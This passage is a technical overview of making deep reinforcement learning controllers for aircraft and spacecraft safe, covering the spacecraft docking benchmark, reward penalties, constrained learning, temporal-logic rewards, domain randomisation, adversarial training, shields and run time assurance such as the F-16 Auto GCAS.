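# Safe and reliable training of deep reinforcement learning controllers for aircraft and spacecraft

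## How a flight controller is trained by reinforcement learning, and what safety means for it

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) produces a controller by trial and error. A neural network issues commands to a simulated vehicle, a program scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that later commands earn higher scores. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes DRL models as candidates to replace older software on aircraft and spacecraft. One attraction, according to *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2024), is that a trained network can react in real time when the mission or the surroundings change, whereas conventional spacecraft operations need constant human monitoring and adjustment.

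It is hard to gather enough evidence that a neural network controller is safe for aviation. The network may fly thousands of simulated missions without a fault and still issue a dangerous command in a state that none of them reached, and the evidence needs to cover such states too.

A flight controller, learned or not, turns measurements of the vehicle's state into commands at a fixed interval. In the simple airplane model that *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare verification software, the state is twelve numbers, three each for the airplane's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The controller outputs three forces and three turning moments, which a real aircraft would produce with its engines and control surfaces. Most of the difficulty comes from what engineers call the closed loop, the controller and vehicle together, in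 which each command changes the state from which the controller computes the next command.

Flight control covers two jobs. Attitude control governs which way the vehicle points, and guidance governs where it goes and how fast. In one attitude control benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues, a network reads the rotation and orientation of a rigid body and sets three torques every tenth of a second. An aircraft has to bank to turn, so its attitude and path depend on each other, but a spacecraft with thrusters on every side can move without rotating, and researchers often study its path alone. *safe-autonomy-sims*, a package of simulated spacecraft tasks on PyPI, includes tasks with and without attitude control. In its harder inspection tasks, the controller has to turn the spacecraft as well as move it. The simpler ones assume that the spacecraft always points at its target, so a good result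 on them is no evidence that the controller can handle attitude.

### The docking problem

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (Ravaioli et al., 2022) proposed shared simulated tasks on which research groups could train and compare controllers. Its docking problem has since become a common test for methods of making learned controllers safe. A small spacecraft, the deputy, must reach another, the chief, without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The chief is passive and follows a circular orbit around the Earth. The deputy has a mass of 12 kg and thrusters that push with at most 1 newton along each axis. The simulator treats both spacecraft as points, so the task covers only guidance.

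Positions are relative to the chief, which sits at the origin. The x axis points away from the Earth and the y axis along the chief's direction of travel. In the two-dimensional version the deputy moves according to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation of relative motion in orbit:

x″ = 2n·y′ + 3n²·x + Fx/m

y″ = −2n·x′ + Fy/m

One prime marks a velocity, and two primes mark an acceleration. Fx and Fy are the thrusts. The constant n, called the mean motion, is the angle the chief travels along its orbit each second. It is 0.001027 radians, so an orbit takes about 102 minutes. The three-dimensional version adds z″ = −n²·z + Fz/m for motion out of the orbital plane.

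The terms in n are there because the frame of reference turns with the orbit. They push a deputy that is above or below the chief further away from it, and they bend its path as it moves. At 100 m above the chief, the term 3n²·x is about 0.0003 m/s², while full thrust on one axis gives 0.083 m/s², so the thrusters can easily overcome these effects. The equations are also linear, and four numbers describe the whole state in the plane. This is about as easy as a flight problem gets, so a method that cannot supply evidence here is unlikely to supply it for an airliner.

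The speed limit, in metres per second, is

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance

At 100 m the speed limit is 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 100 = 0.405 m/s, and at 10 m it is 0.221 m/s. A deputy moving exactly at the limit would take about five minutes to cover the 90 m in between. Full thrust against the motion would stop it from 0.405 m/s in about five seconds, within a metre.

### The training loop

In DRL, the trained network is called the policy, and it maps an observation to an action. The designer chooses which parts of the state to include in the observation, and often rescales or supplements them. For docking, Hamilton and colleagues supply eight numbers: position and velocity in three dimensions, the current speed, and the speed limit at the current distance. The observation can also omit part of the state. In a related task, where the deputy flies around the chief to inspect 99 points on its surface,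 the network receives the number of points inspected so far, but not which ones.

The action in the docking problem is the thrust along each axis. After each action the simulator advances the equations of motion by one timestep, here one second, and a reward function returns a single number. The version in Hamilton and colleagues adds up six terms:

- a reward for getting closer, which totals about 0.87 over an approach from 100 m to 10 m, whatever the route;
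- a penalty of 0.01 times the change in velocity that the thrusters produce, which stands for fuel;
- a penalty of 0.01 times the excess, in metres per second, whenever the deputy is over the speed limit;
- a penalty of 0.01 for every timestep;
- a reward of 1 for docking;
- a penalty of 1 for a crash, meaning arrival at more than 0.2 m/s.

An episode is one complete run. It starts with the deputy at a random position 100 to 150 m from the chief, and it ends when the deputy docks, crashes, strays beyond 800 m or reaches 2,000 timesteps.

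Training aims to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.99 for the inspection task. With that value, a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away counts for only 0.05 now. In a five-minute docking approach at one step per second, the reward for docking would therefore count for very little at the start. This is one reason the deputy also receives a small reward along the way for getting closer.

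At first the network's commands are close to random. The training algorithm records the observation, action and reward at every step and repeatedly uses these records to adjust the network's weights. In the 2024 experiments, each controller trained for 5 million timesteps, which for docking is 58 days of simulated flight, much of it flown badly. The training happens in a simulator because trial and error can include collisions. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) points out that a policy trained this way can perform badly on a real machine, because the simulator is only an approximation.

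Two training algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns only from actions that the current policy chose. It collects a batch of steps, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better actions more likely, while limiting how far one update can shift the policy. Then it discards the batch and collects a new one.

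Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, such as those chosen by earlier versions of the policy. It stores past steps in a memory and uses them to train a second network, the critic, which predicts the return of a given action in a given state. SAC then trains the policy to favour actions with high predicted returns, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

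### Safety and liveness

The usual definitions of safety for a trained controller come from the theory of computer programs. They concern trajectories, the sequences of states that the closed loop passes through.

A safety property requires that a bad state is never reached. Mandal and colleagues write it as a condition on every state of every possible trajectory. For example, an aircraft must never enter a near mid-air collision, which Sasaki and colleagues define as coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft. A liveness property requires that a good state is eventually reached, so every infinite trajectory must contain at least one state in which the condition holds. An example is that an aircraft that has started to climb eventually reaches its assigned altitude.

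A finite recording can prove that an aircraft violated a safety property, because it contains the bad state, but it cannot prove that the aircraft violated a liveness property, because the aircraft might have reached its goal after the recording ended. Engineers often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. In one benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues, a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) must settle near an altitude of 1 m within five seconds. Strictly speaking, the deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, with "not there after five seconds" as the bad state. It also makes the requirement more useful, because a liveness property sets no limit on how long the aircraft may take, and its fuel is limited.

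A controller can easily satisfy either property alone, by keeping an aircraft on the ground to avoid mid-air collisions or by flying a deputy spacecraft at its chief on full thrust to reach it. Operators want both, and a task that requires both is called a reach-while-avoid task. It is defined by a set of initial states, a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states, and the unsafe set may not overlap with either of the others. A controller solves the task if every trajectory from every initial state enters the goal set at some time and stays outside the unsafe set at all times.

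In docking, the goal set is a small region around the chief. The unsafe set contains every combination of position and velocity that breaks the speed limit, so a deputy 10 m from the chief is safe at 0.2 m/s but unsafe at 0.3 m/s. One timestep over the limit counts as a violation, even if the deputy then slows down and docks successfully.

### Why a good average does not settle the matter

The word "every" in these definitions causes the trouble. Hamilton and colleagues (2022) use a hand-written rule that keeps a pendulum upright by pushing against the tilt in proportion to its angle, up to a maximum force. The rule has one coefficient and one limit, so an engineer can tell from it what the controller will do at any angle and which requirement each part serves.

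A docking controller with four inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and two outputs has 67,586 adjustable numbers. Anyone with the file can compute the command for any one state in well under a second. But nobody can tell by reading the numbers how the network behaves over all states, or which of them implement the speed limit, because no one wrote them to implement anything. People call a network opaque, or a black box, in this sense. A network with only 20 neurons in each hidden layer still has 562 numbers, and is no easier to read in practice.

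The remaining option is to run the controller and count the outcomes. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this for docking controllers of several sizes in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. They trained each controller with PPO and then simulated 4,000 approaches that started at rest from random points up to 10 m from the chief along each axis.

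| Neurons per hidden layer | Safe runs (%) | Runs that docked (%) | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100 | 10 | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11 | 100 | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30 | 100 | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5 | 100 | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100 | 99 | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92 | 100 | 51 |

The network with 32 neurons per layer docked every time but was safe in only one run out of twenty. The network with 64 also docked every time, so the docking rate alone does not distinguish the two. The smallest network never broke a safety rule but seldom docked. Safety does not improve steadily with network size. Some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance, because the outcome of DRL depends on the random numbers used in training. Hamilton and colleagues trained every configuration ten times in their 2022 study for that reason.

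The reward function partly explains how a controller can score well and still break the speed limit. Under the six terms above, where the limit is 0.4 m/s, a deputy that flies at 0.5 m/s covers four metres in eight seconds instead of ten. This reduces its time penalties by 0.02 and adds a speeding penalty of only 0.008. The designers of that reward judged that it produces the behaviour they wanted, and perhaps it usually does, but it penalises breaking the limit only lightly. Unlike the return, the safety property does not average over these terms, so saving time cannot offset a violation.

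The network with two layers of 64 neurons was the only one with 100% for both. If all 4,000 of its runs were clean, with no rounding, then we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 run in 1,300 would fail. This bound applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs, all of which began at rest. It does not apply to any single combination of position and velocity, and the sample may well have missed a small pocket of bad states if one exists.

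In a closed loop, a controller's errors can compound. A slightly wrong command moves the vehicle slightly off its usual path, where the network has had less training and may err by more. A gust or a faulty sensor can put a real aircraft in the same position in one step. Researchers mostly address the problem with filters that check each command in flight and override the unsafe ones, or with mathematical proofs of safety that cover a whole region of states at once. Regulators are used to tracing every piece of software to a written requirement, and so far they have found little in the network itself that they can trace this way.

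### One name, several problems

Results on "the docking problem" need some care, because research groups have changed it to suit their purposes.

| Study | Starting position | Docking region | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravaioli and colleagues, 2022 | 150 m from the chief | radius 0.5 m | the original |
| Hamilton and colleagues, 2022 | 100–150 m, at rest | radius 20 m | action bounded at 1 m/s² instead of 1 N |
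| Hamilton and colleagues, 2024 | 100–150 m, moving | radius 10 m | thrust limit of 1 N or 0.1 N; speed limit counts distance from the edge of the docking region |
| Mandal and colleagues, *Safe and Reliable Training* | within 5 m | radius 0.25 m in training, a 0.7 m square in the proof | no speed or speed limit in the observation |
| Mandal and colleagues, *Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* | squares reaching up to 11 m from the chief along each axis | radius 0.5 m, later a 0.7 m square | |
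| Sasaki and colleagues, 2026 | 70–106 m along each axis, moving | none | asks only that the deputy obey the speed limit for 40 seconds |

Some of these changes are larger than they look. An acceleration of 1 m/s², if taken literally, is twelve times what a force of 1 N gives a 12 kg spacecraft. A docking radius of 20 m removes the last and slowest part of the approach, and starting within 5 m removes nearly all the rest.

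Starting speeds also matter. In the benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the deputy may begin with up to 0.28 m/s along each axis. At the nearest corner of the starting region, this gives a combined speed of up to 0.396 m/s against a limit of 0.403 m/s, a margin of only 0.007 m/s. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking*, a worked example from the makers of one of the verification programs, halves the starting speeds, which raises the margin at the same corner to about 0.2 m/s. Ravaioli and colleagues warned that small differences in rewards or action spaces can drastically change how hard such a task is. The same evidently goes for starting states, so a success rate or a proof from one row of the table cannot be compared directly with one from another.

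## Rewards, constraints and varied simulation

The most direct way to make a learned controller safer is to change its training. Designers can penalise safety violations, limit how much violation remains after training, or vary the simulated vehicle so that the policy encounters more of the ways a real one might behave. The trained network then needs no extra onboard software or hardware, which suits small satellites with little spare computing power.

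### Penalties for violations

Under the docking reward, a deputy that exceeds the speed limit can avoid more in time penalties than it incurs in speeding and fuel penalties, even close to the chief. About 10 m from the chief, where the limit is 0.22 m/s, travelling at 0.33 m/s for ten seconds avoids 0.05 in time penalties but adds 0.011 in speeding penalties and about 0.002 in fuel penalties.

A general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Leave out fuel and discounting, and call the speed limit L, the deputy's speed v, the distance D and the weight of the speeding penalty w. Speeding pays if

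0.01 × (D/L − D/v) > w × (v − L) × D/v

which simplifies to

w < 0.01/L

At 100 m from the chief, speeding increases the total reward for any weight w below 0.025. Next to the chief the threshold is 0.05, so the incentive to speed is strongest where the deputy has the least room to stop. The threshold also depends on the time penalty. A designer who doubles that penalty to get faster docking has to double w as well, or speeding may increase the total reward again. Penalties can work if the designer chooses them well, and in some experiments they rivalled training behind a filter that overrides unsafe commands.

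The problem gets harder as rewards get more complex. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) uses PPO to bring a simulated F-18 out of a flat spin, in which a stalled aircraft rotates as it falls, with its nose near the horizon. The reward penalises only the rotation while the aircraft rotates faster than about 10 degrees per second. Below that rate, it also rewards reaching the target attitude.

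They also used reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress to speed up training. They scored each state by its closeness to the target and added γ × (next score) − (current score) to the reward at every step. Over an episode, these terms cancel except for the first and last scores, so the shaping does not change which policy is best.

The penalty for a failed run was set at 1,000 points because the best runs scored about 30,000. A policy that scores 30,000 when it succeeds and −1,000 when it fails would still average more than one that never fails and scores 28,000, as long as it fails in fewer than about 6% of runs. Discounting weakens the penalty further. With the study's timestep of 0.01 seconds and γ of 0.99, the penalty for a failure five seconds away shrinks from 1,000 points to about 7.

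The trained policy recovered the aircraft. It took over at about 8,500 feet, after 30 seconds of spinning, and lost about 4,000 feet while stopping the rotation. The control surfaces chattered back and forth, which Sayyed and colleagues attribute to the lack of a penalty on rapid changes. Neither the network's inputs nor the reward terms include altitude, so the policy would issue the same commands for the same spin at 3,000 feet. Sayyed and colleagues state that the policy also handles upsets it did not train on, but they give no success rate or guarantee.

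### Limits on expected cost

With a penalty, the designer has to guess a price for violations. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer set a limit and leaves the price to training. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost alongside the reward, for example 1 for every timestep over the speed limit. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the task is to

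maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost that the designer will tolerate. Most methods fold the limit into the objective with the Lagrangian formula, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

For a given multiplier λ, the policy trains in the ordinary way on the reward minus λ times the cost. Meanwhile, the algorithm raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d. If the cost in docking is excess speed, λ could start at 0.01 and would rise until speeding no longer gained the policy more reward than it lost to the penalty. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the procedure converges to the best policy within the limit, given infinite data.

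Even that policy may violate the safety property, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit d is 1 and each timestep of speeding has a cost of 1. A controller that never speeds in 99 approaches but speeds for 100 timesteps in the hundredth has an average cost of 1, so it meets the limit. The average also covers all starting positions, so the approaches with speeding may all start in one corner of the starting region. If costs are discounted, violations late in an approach add almost nothing to the total, just as a distant docking reward does.

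Setting d to zero closes these gaps in theory, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But the algorithm estimates the average cost from a sample of episodes, which may not include rare failures.

Reported violation rates need careful interpretation for a similar reason. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), a simulated spacecraft with a robot arm catches a tumbling object. Over 1,000 trials, the contact force exceeded its limit in 0.27% of timesteps. It could have exceeded the limit for a long time in a few captures or very briefly in nearly all of them. The violations occur at first contact, which suggests that there were many brief ones.

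Constrained methods have not done well on aircraft. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, tested several on a simulated small airplane that had to follow waypoints while staying between 15 and 20 m/s and above 400 m. Every method had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes during training. Two brought the constraint cost close to zero, but only near the end of training, and neither could fly the course. A third reduced violations but scored far below the unconstrained controller. It used a state-dependent multiplier, which *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) presents as a remedy for averaging over trajectories. The airplane task was deliberately harsh, and some waypoints could not be reached within the limits.

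Strict enforcement of limits can also discourage a spacecraft from docking. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, started from a method without a multiplier. When the spacecraft breaks a limit, the algorithm cuts off its future rewards with a probability that grows with the violation, so no immediate gain can make up for it. But their speed limit tightens close to the dock, so the spacecraft risks losing all later rewards if it enters that region and can avoid this risk by hovering just outside. By their analysis, if the cut-off probability inside is 30% per step, hovering earns more overall unless the docked state earns more than 40 times as much reward per step.

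Their simulated CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, did this, entering the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completing the task. Arora and colleagues then added a separate training signal, which violations do not cut off, for every step spent within the docking tolerances. Completion rose to 79.4%, while compliance with the limits fell from 97.1% to 94.5%. They attribute the whole drop to a line-of-sight limit they consider less critical. An unconstrained PPO controller docked even more often, but with 83.9% compliance.

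### Requirements over time

The reward and the cost are both sums over timesteps, while a safety property depends on the single worst one. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can express this directly. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form h(x) ≥ 0, which it combines with operators such as "always" and "eventually" over a time interval. In STL the docking problem reads:

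always[0, 2000] (0.2 + 2n × distance − speed ≥ 0) and eventually[0, 2000] (0.5 − distance ≥ 0)

STL also assigns each trajectory a robustness, a number that is positive when the trajectory meets the requirement with a margin and negative when it violates it. The robustness of an inequality is h(x). "Always" takes the minimum over the interval, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. If the deputy's smallest margin below the speed limit is 0.02 m/s and it gets within 0.1 m of the chief, the robustness is min(0.02, 0.4) = 0.02. If the deputy ever exceeds the limit by 0.01 m/s, the robustness is at most −0.01, however quickly it docks.

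That makes robustness an attractive reward, but it depends on the whole trajectory, while a reward in reinforcement learning is supposed to depend only on the current state and action. Storing the history in the state soon makes the learning problem too large. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, instead use an automaton, a small state machine that records only which parts of the requirement are still unresolved.

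*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) avoids using the history by computing a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The policy receives the time as an extra input and is rewarded for staying near the middle of the tube. In one test, a spacecraft had to pass through either of two regions between seconds 7 and 8, reach a goal between seconds 14 and 15, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The trained policy met these requirements within its actuator limits, while a conventional tube controller exceeded them.

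However, the tube reward is again a sum over timesteps, so a controller can still increase its total reward by leaving the tube briefly. In another test, which involved balancing a pole on a cart, the cart briefly left its tube. Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting, and they leave hard guarantees to future work.

### Conformal prediction on a simulated F-16

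In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) use STL to check commands during flight instead of including it in the reward. A PPO policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, which must hold its airspeed within 5% of a target for the last ten seconds of a one-minute run. The simulation is greatly simplified, with the aircraft in straight and level flight and only its airspeed and engine power varying.

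Before each command takes effect, a shield predicts the airspeed over the next six steps with a linear formula and puts an error margin around the prediction. If any throttle setting satisfies the requirement even at the worst edge of the margin, the shield picks one that does. Beirami and Islam compared the policy alone, with a simple limit on how fast the throttle can move, and with this shield. They ran each version 20 times under increasingly hard conditions. The hardest combined a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, noise, delay and a sudden change of target speed.

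| Conditions | Requirement | Policy alone | With rate limit | With conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | within 5% for 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | within 4% for 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | within 3% for 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | within 2% for 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The shield clearly helped, but it slowed the response. After a change of target speed in nominal conditions, the airspeed took 6.3 seconds to settle instead of 2.3. The 95% rate comes from 19 of 20 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 75% and nearly 100%. The shield beat the plain rate limit by four runs, which may be due to chance.

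The error margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns past prediction errors into an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value. For example, an engineer could collect 99 errors on data not used to fit the predictor, sort them by size and take the 90th smallest as the margin. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

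This guarantee covers the prediction, not whether the controller will succeed, since there may be no throttle setting that satisfies the requirement. It also holds only on average across the conditions in the calibration data, so misses may cluster in the most difficult moments. Beirami and Islam allowed a 30% chance of a miss at each step. Over six steps these chances add up to more than 100%, so the one-step guarantee does not extend to the six-step forecast.

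The guarantee does not hold when flight conditions differ from the calibration data. If the margin is 2 ft/s and a change in the aircraft's drag shifts every prediction by 3 ft/s, most intervals will miss the true value. Beirami and Islam calibrated on nominal flights by the policy without its shield, so the guarantee does not cover the strong test. The shield's interventions also alter the conditions somewhat. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for a shift, but they need a bound on its size. The 95% is therefore a test result, which conformal prediction does not guarantee under new conditions.

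### Varying the simulated vehicle

Training can also prepare a policy for a vehicle that differs from its model. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical parameters at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until the end. For one small drone, *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) recommends varying mass by 20% either way, thrust by 15% and drag by 30%.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two real racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch, using different amounts of randomisation around each drone's measured parameters. They then flew each policy three times for 12 seconds and counted the gates it passed.

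| Randomisation | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |

Policies trained without randomisation performed at least as well as the others in simulation but failed within seconds in real flight. Randomisation of 10% was enough to prevent these failures, while 30% mostly made the drones slower. Randomisation did not help outside its range. In simulation, policies trained for one drone crashed in nearly every run on the other, even with 30% randomisation.

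Random draws also rarely produce the worst combinations. If six parameters vary independently, the chance that all six fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in a million. Training optimizes the policy for the average draw and may never include the combination that would make it fail.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the random draws with a second network that learns to make the controller fail. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues applied it to a simulated 4.9 kg airplane that follows looping paths in wind and turbulence (*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, 2025). At every step the adversary shifts the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, within limits on distance and speed based on flight data. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's.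 The two networks take turns training with PPO, and each stays fixed while the other trains.

For comparison, Marquis and colleagues trained controllers against random shifts within the same bounds. They trained four controllers of each kind and flew each one 1,000 times against an adversary that had trained on a separate, conventional controller. The table gives average distances from the path.

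| Training | Rounds | Mean error (m) | Largest error in a run (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 |

Adversarial training produced the worst controllers after 100 rounds, probably because they had not yet learned to fly before the adversary began to disturb them. After 500 rounds it produced the best. It reduced the largest errors more than the mean error. The other controllers occasionally strayed up to 25 m from the path, while the adversarially trained ones rarely strayed more than 15 m. Another controller, trained for 1,000 rounds, had a mean error of 2.77 m under adversarial shifts, compared with 5.96 m for the conventional controller.

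An adversary of this kind may not find the hardest cases. It can change only what its designers allow, which here excluded sensor faults and errors in the aircraft's mass. The adversary in the four-way comparison was also trained against a different controller, so one trained against the finished network might find larger errors. Marquis and colleagues caution that other formulations and tuning could give different results, and they have not yet tested the controller in flight.

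## Filters that override unsafe commands

The training methods above can make violations rarer but cannot rule them out. A filter checks each of the network's commands just before the vehicle carries it out, and changes any that would lead to a violation, without altering the network itself. Engineers then only have to prove that the filter keeps the vehicle safe whatever the network commands. That proof does not get harder as the network grows, and it still holds after retraining.

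Computer scientists usually call such a filter a shield and derive it from a formal specification, while control engineers call it run time assurance (RTA) and derive it from the equations of motion.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the idea with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

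The construction has five steps:

1. Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, and a program translates them into an automaton that tracks whether a run has broken any of them.
2. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes the tank coarsely. It has to allow everything that the real tank could do.
3. The program combines the two into a game. In each turn the environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and then the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if it breaks a requirement.
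4. The program computes the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid losing for ever. It starts with all states that break no requirement, removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
5. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks commands to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, filling the tank.

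A shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy selects one, or it can check the selected action and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method also works with a policy already trained without a shield. Filters for flight control generally act after the policy. A docking controller, for example, outputs thrust as a continuous number, so it has no list of actions from which to remove the unsafe ones.

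Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. Both results depend on the abstraction. For example, if a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could flood the tank, and the shield would allow it. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shields to ω-regular specifications, a larger class that includes liveness properties.

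For spacecraft, the harder problem is the number of cells in the abstraction. Docking in a plane involves four continuous variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals produces 100 million cells. In three dimensions there are six variables, which produce a trillion cells. Run time assurance (RTA) avoids this problem by working directly with the continuous state.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

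The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an RTA system, has been in service on fighter aircraft since autumn 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it recovered an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 after the student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected that it was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a height it would have lost in about three seconds at the average rate of the dive.

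Auto GCAS has the same parts as a filter for a neural network. The pilot is the primary controller, which performs the task but may fail. A monitor checks for an imminent collision, regardless of why the pilot is diving, and a backup controller flies one simple, well-understood manoeuvre.

Auto GCAS is an encouraging precedent, but its task is easier. It guards against a single hazard, and its primary controller is a trained pilot who seldom needs it to intervene. A network might operate at several limits for most of a flight. Hobbs and colleagues caution that RTA does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

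### Admissible states and safe states

A filter needs a rule for when to override a command. The admissible set contains every state that currently meets the safety constraints, each written as c(s) ≥ 0, where s is the state. For a spacecraft that must not hit an obstacle, c is the distance to the obstacle.

Stepping in at the edge of this set is too late. Suppose the deputy is 1 m from an obstacle and closing at 1 m/s. It has not hit anything, so its state is admissible. At full thrust it brakes at 0.083 m/s² and needs v²/(2 × 0.083) = 6 m to stop, so a collision is certain. To be safe at distance d, its closing speed v has to satisfy

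v² ≤ 2 × 0.083 × d

which allows 0.41 m/s at 1 m and 1.3 m/s at 10 m.

The states that satisfy this inequality form a control invariant safe set. From every state in such a set, some available command keeps the vehicle inside the set, so it can stay there indefinitely. The definition in Hamilton and colleagues requires only that the next state be admissible, which is not enough. For example, a deputy closing on an obstacle at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away will be clear of it one second later but will still crash.

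The safe set cannot be larger than the admissible set, and it is usually smaller because thrust is limited and takes time to act. Its size depends on the vehicle, because stopping distances are ten times as long with 0.1 N thrusters as with 1 N thrusters.

### Four types of run time assurance

RTA designs differ in how they represent the safe set and in what they do at its edge.

An explicit filter uses a formula that engineers work out in advance. The safe set consists of all states for which

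h(s) ≥ 0

or several such conditions at once. Checking a state takes very little computation, but finding h is difficult for vehicles with many state variables, and the known methods often give a set much smaller than it could be.

An implicit filter has no such formula. It simulates the backup controller from the state in question and accepts the state if the simulated trajectory ends well. Write B(t, s) for the state that the vehicle reaches from s after flying under the backup controller for t seconds. Then s is safe if

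c(B(t, s)) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T, and B(T, s) lies in the backup set

The backup set is a small set of states in which the vehicle can certainly remain. If the check did not require the vehicle to reach this set, it would cover only the next T seconds. An airplane cannot stop and stay in place as a car can, so its backup set might consist of circles it can fly safely while it waits.

A deputy spacecraft can coast around a nearby chief on a closed ellipse without using fuel, at least in the linear model, if its velocities satisfy x′ = (n/2)·y and y′ = −2n·x. Its speed on the ellipse never exceeds 2n × its distance from the chief, so it always obeys the docking speed limit, and it stays clear of the chief if the ellipse is large enough.

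Implicit filters are easier to set up and can adapt to a changed model without a new safe set. But they have to run a simulation for every decision. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts, and it checks only a finite number of points along the predicted path.

At the edge of the safe set, a simplex filter switches to the backup controller:

command = network's command, if the predicted next state is safe; backup command, otherwise

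Some versions return control to the network as soon as the vehicle is safe again, while latched versions keep the backup controller active until the vehicle meets a release condition.

An active set-invariance filter (ASIF) instead looks for the smallest correction. At every step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_network‖² over all available commands u, subject to h′(s, u) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

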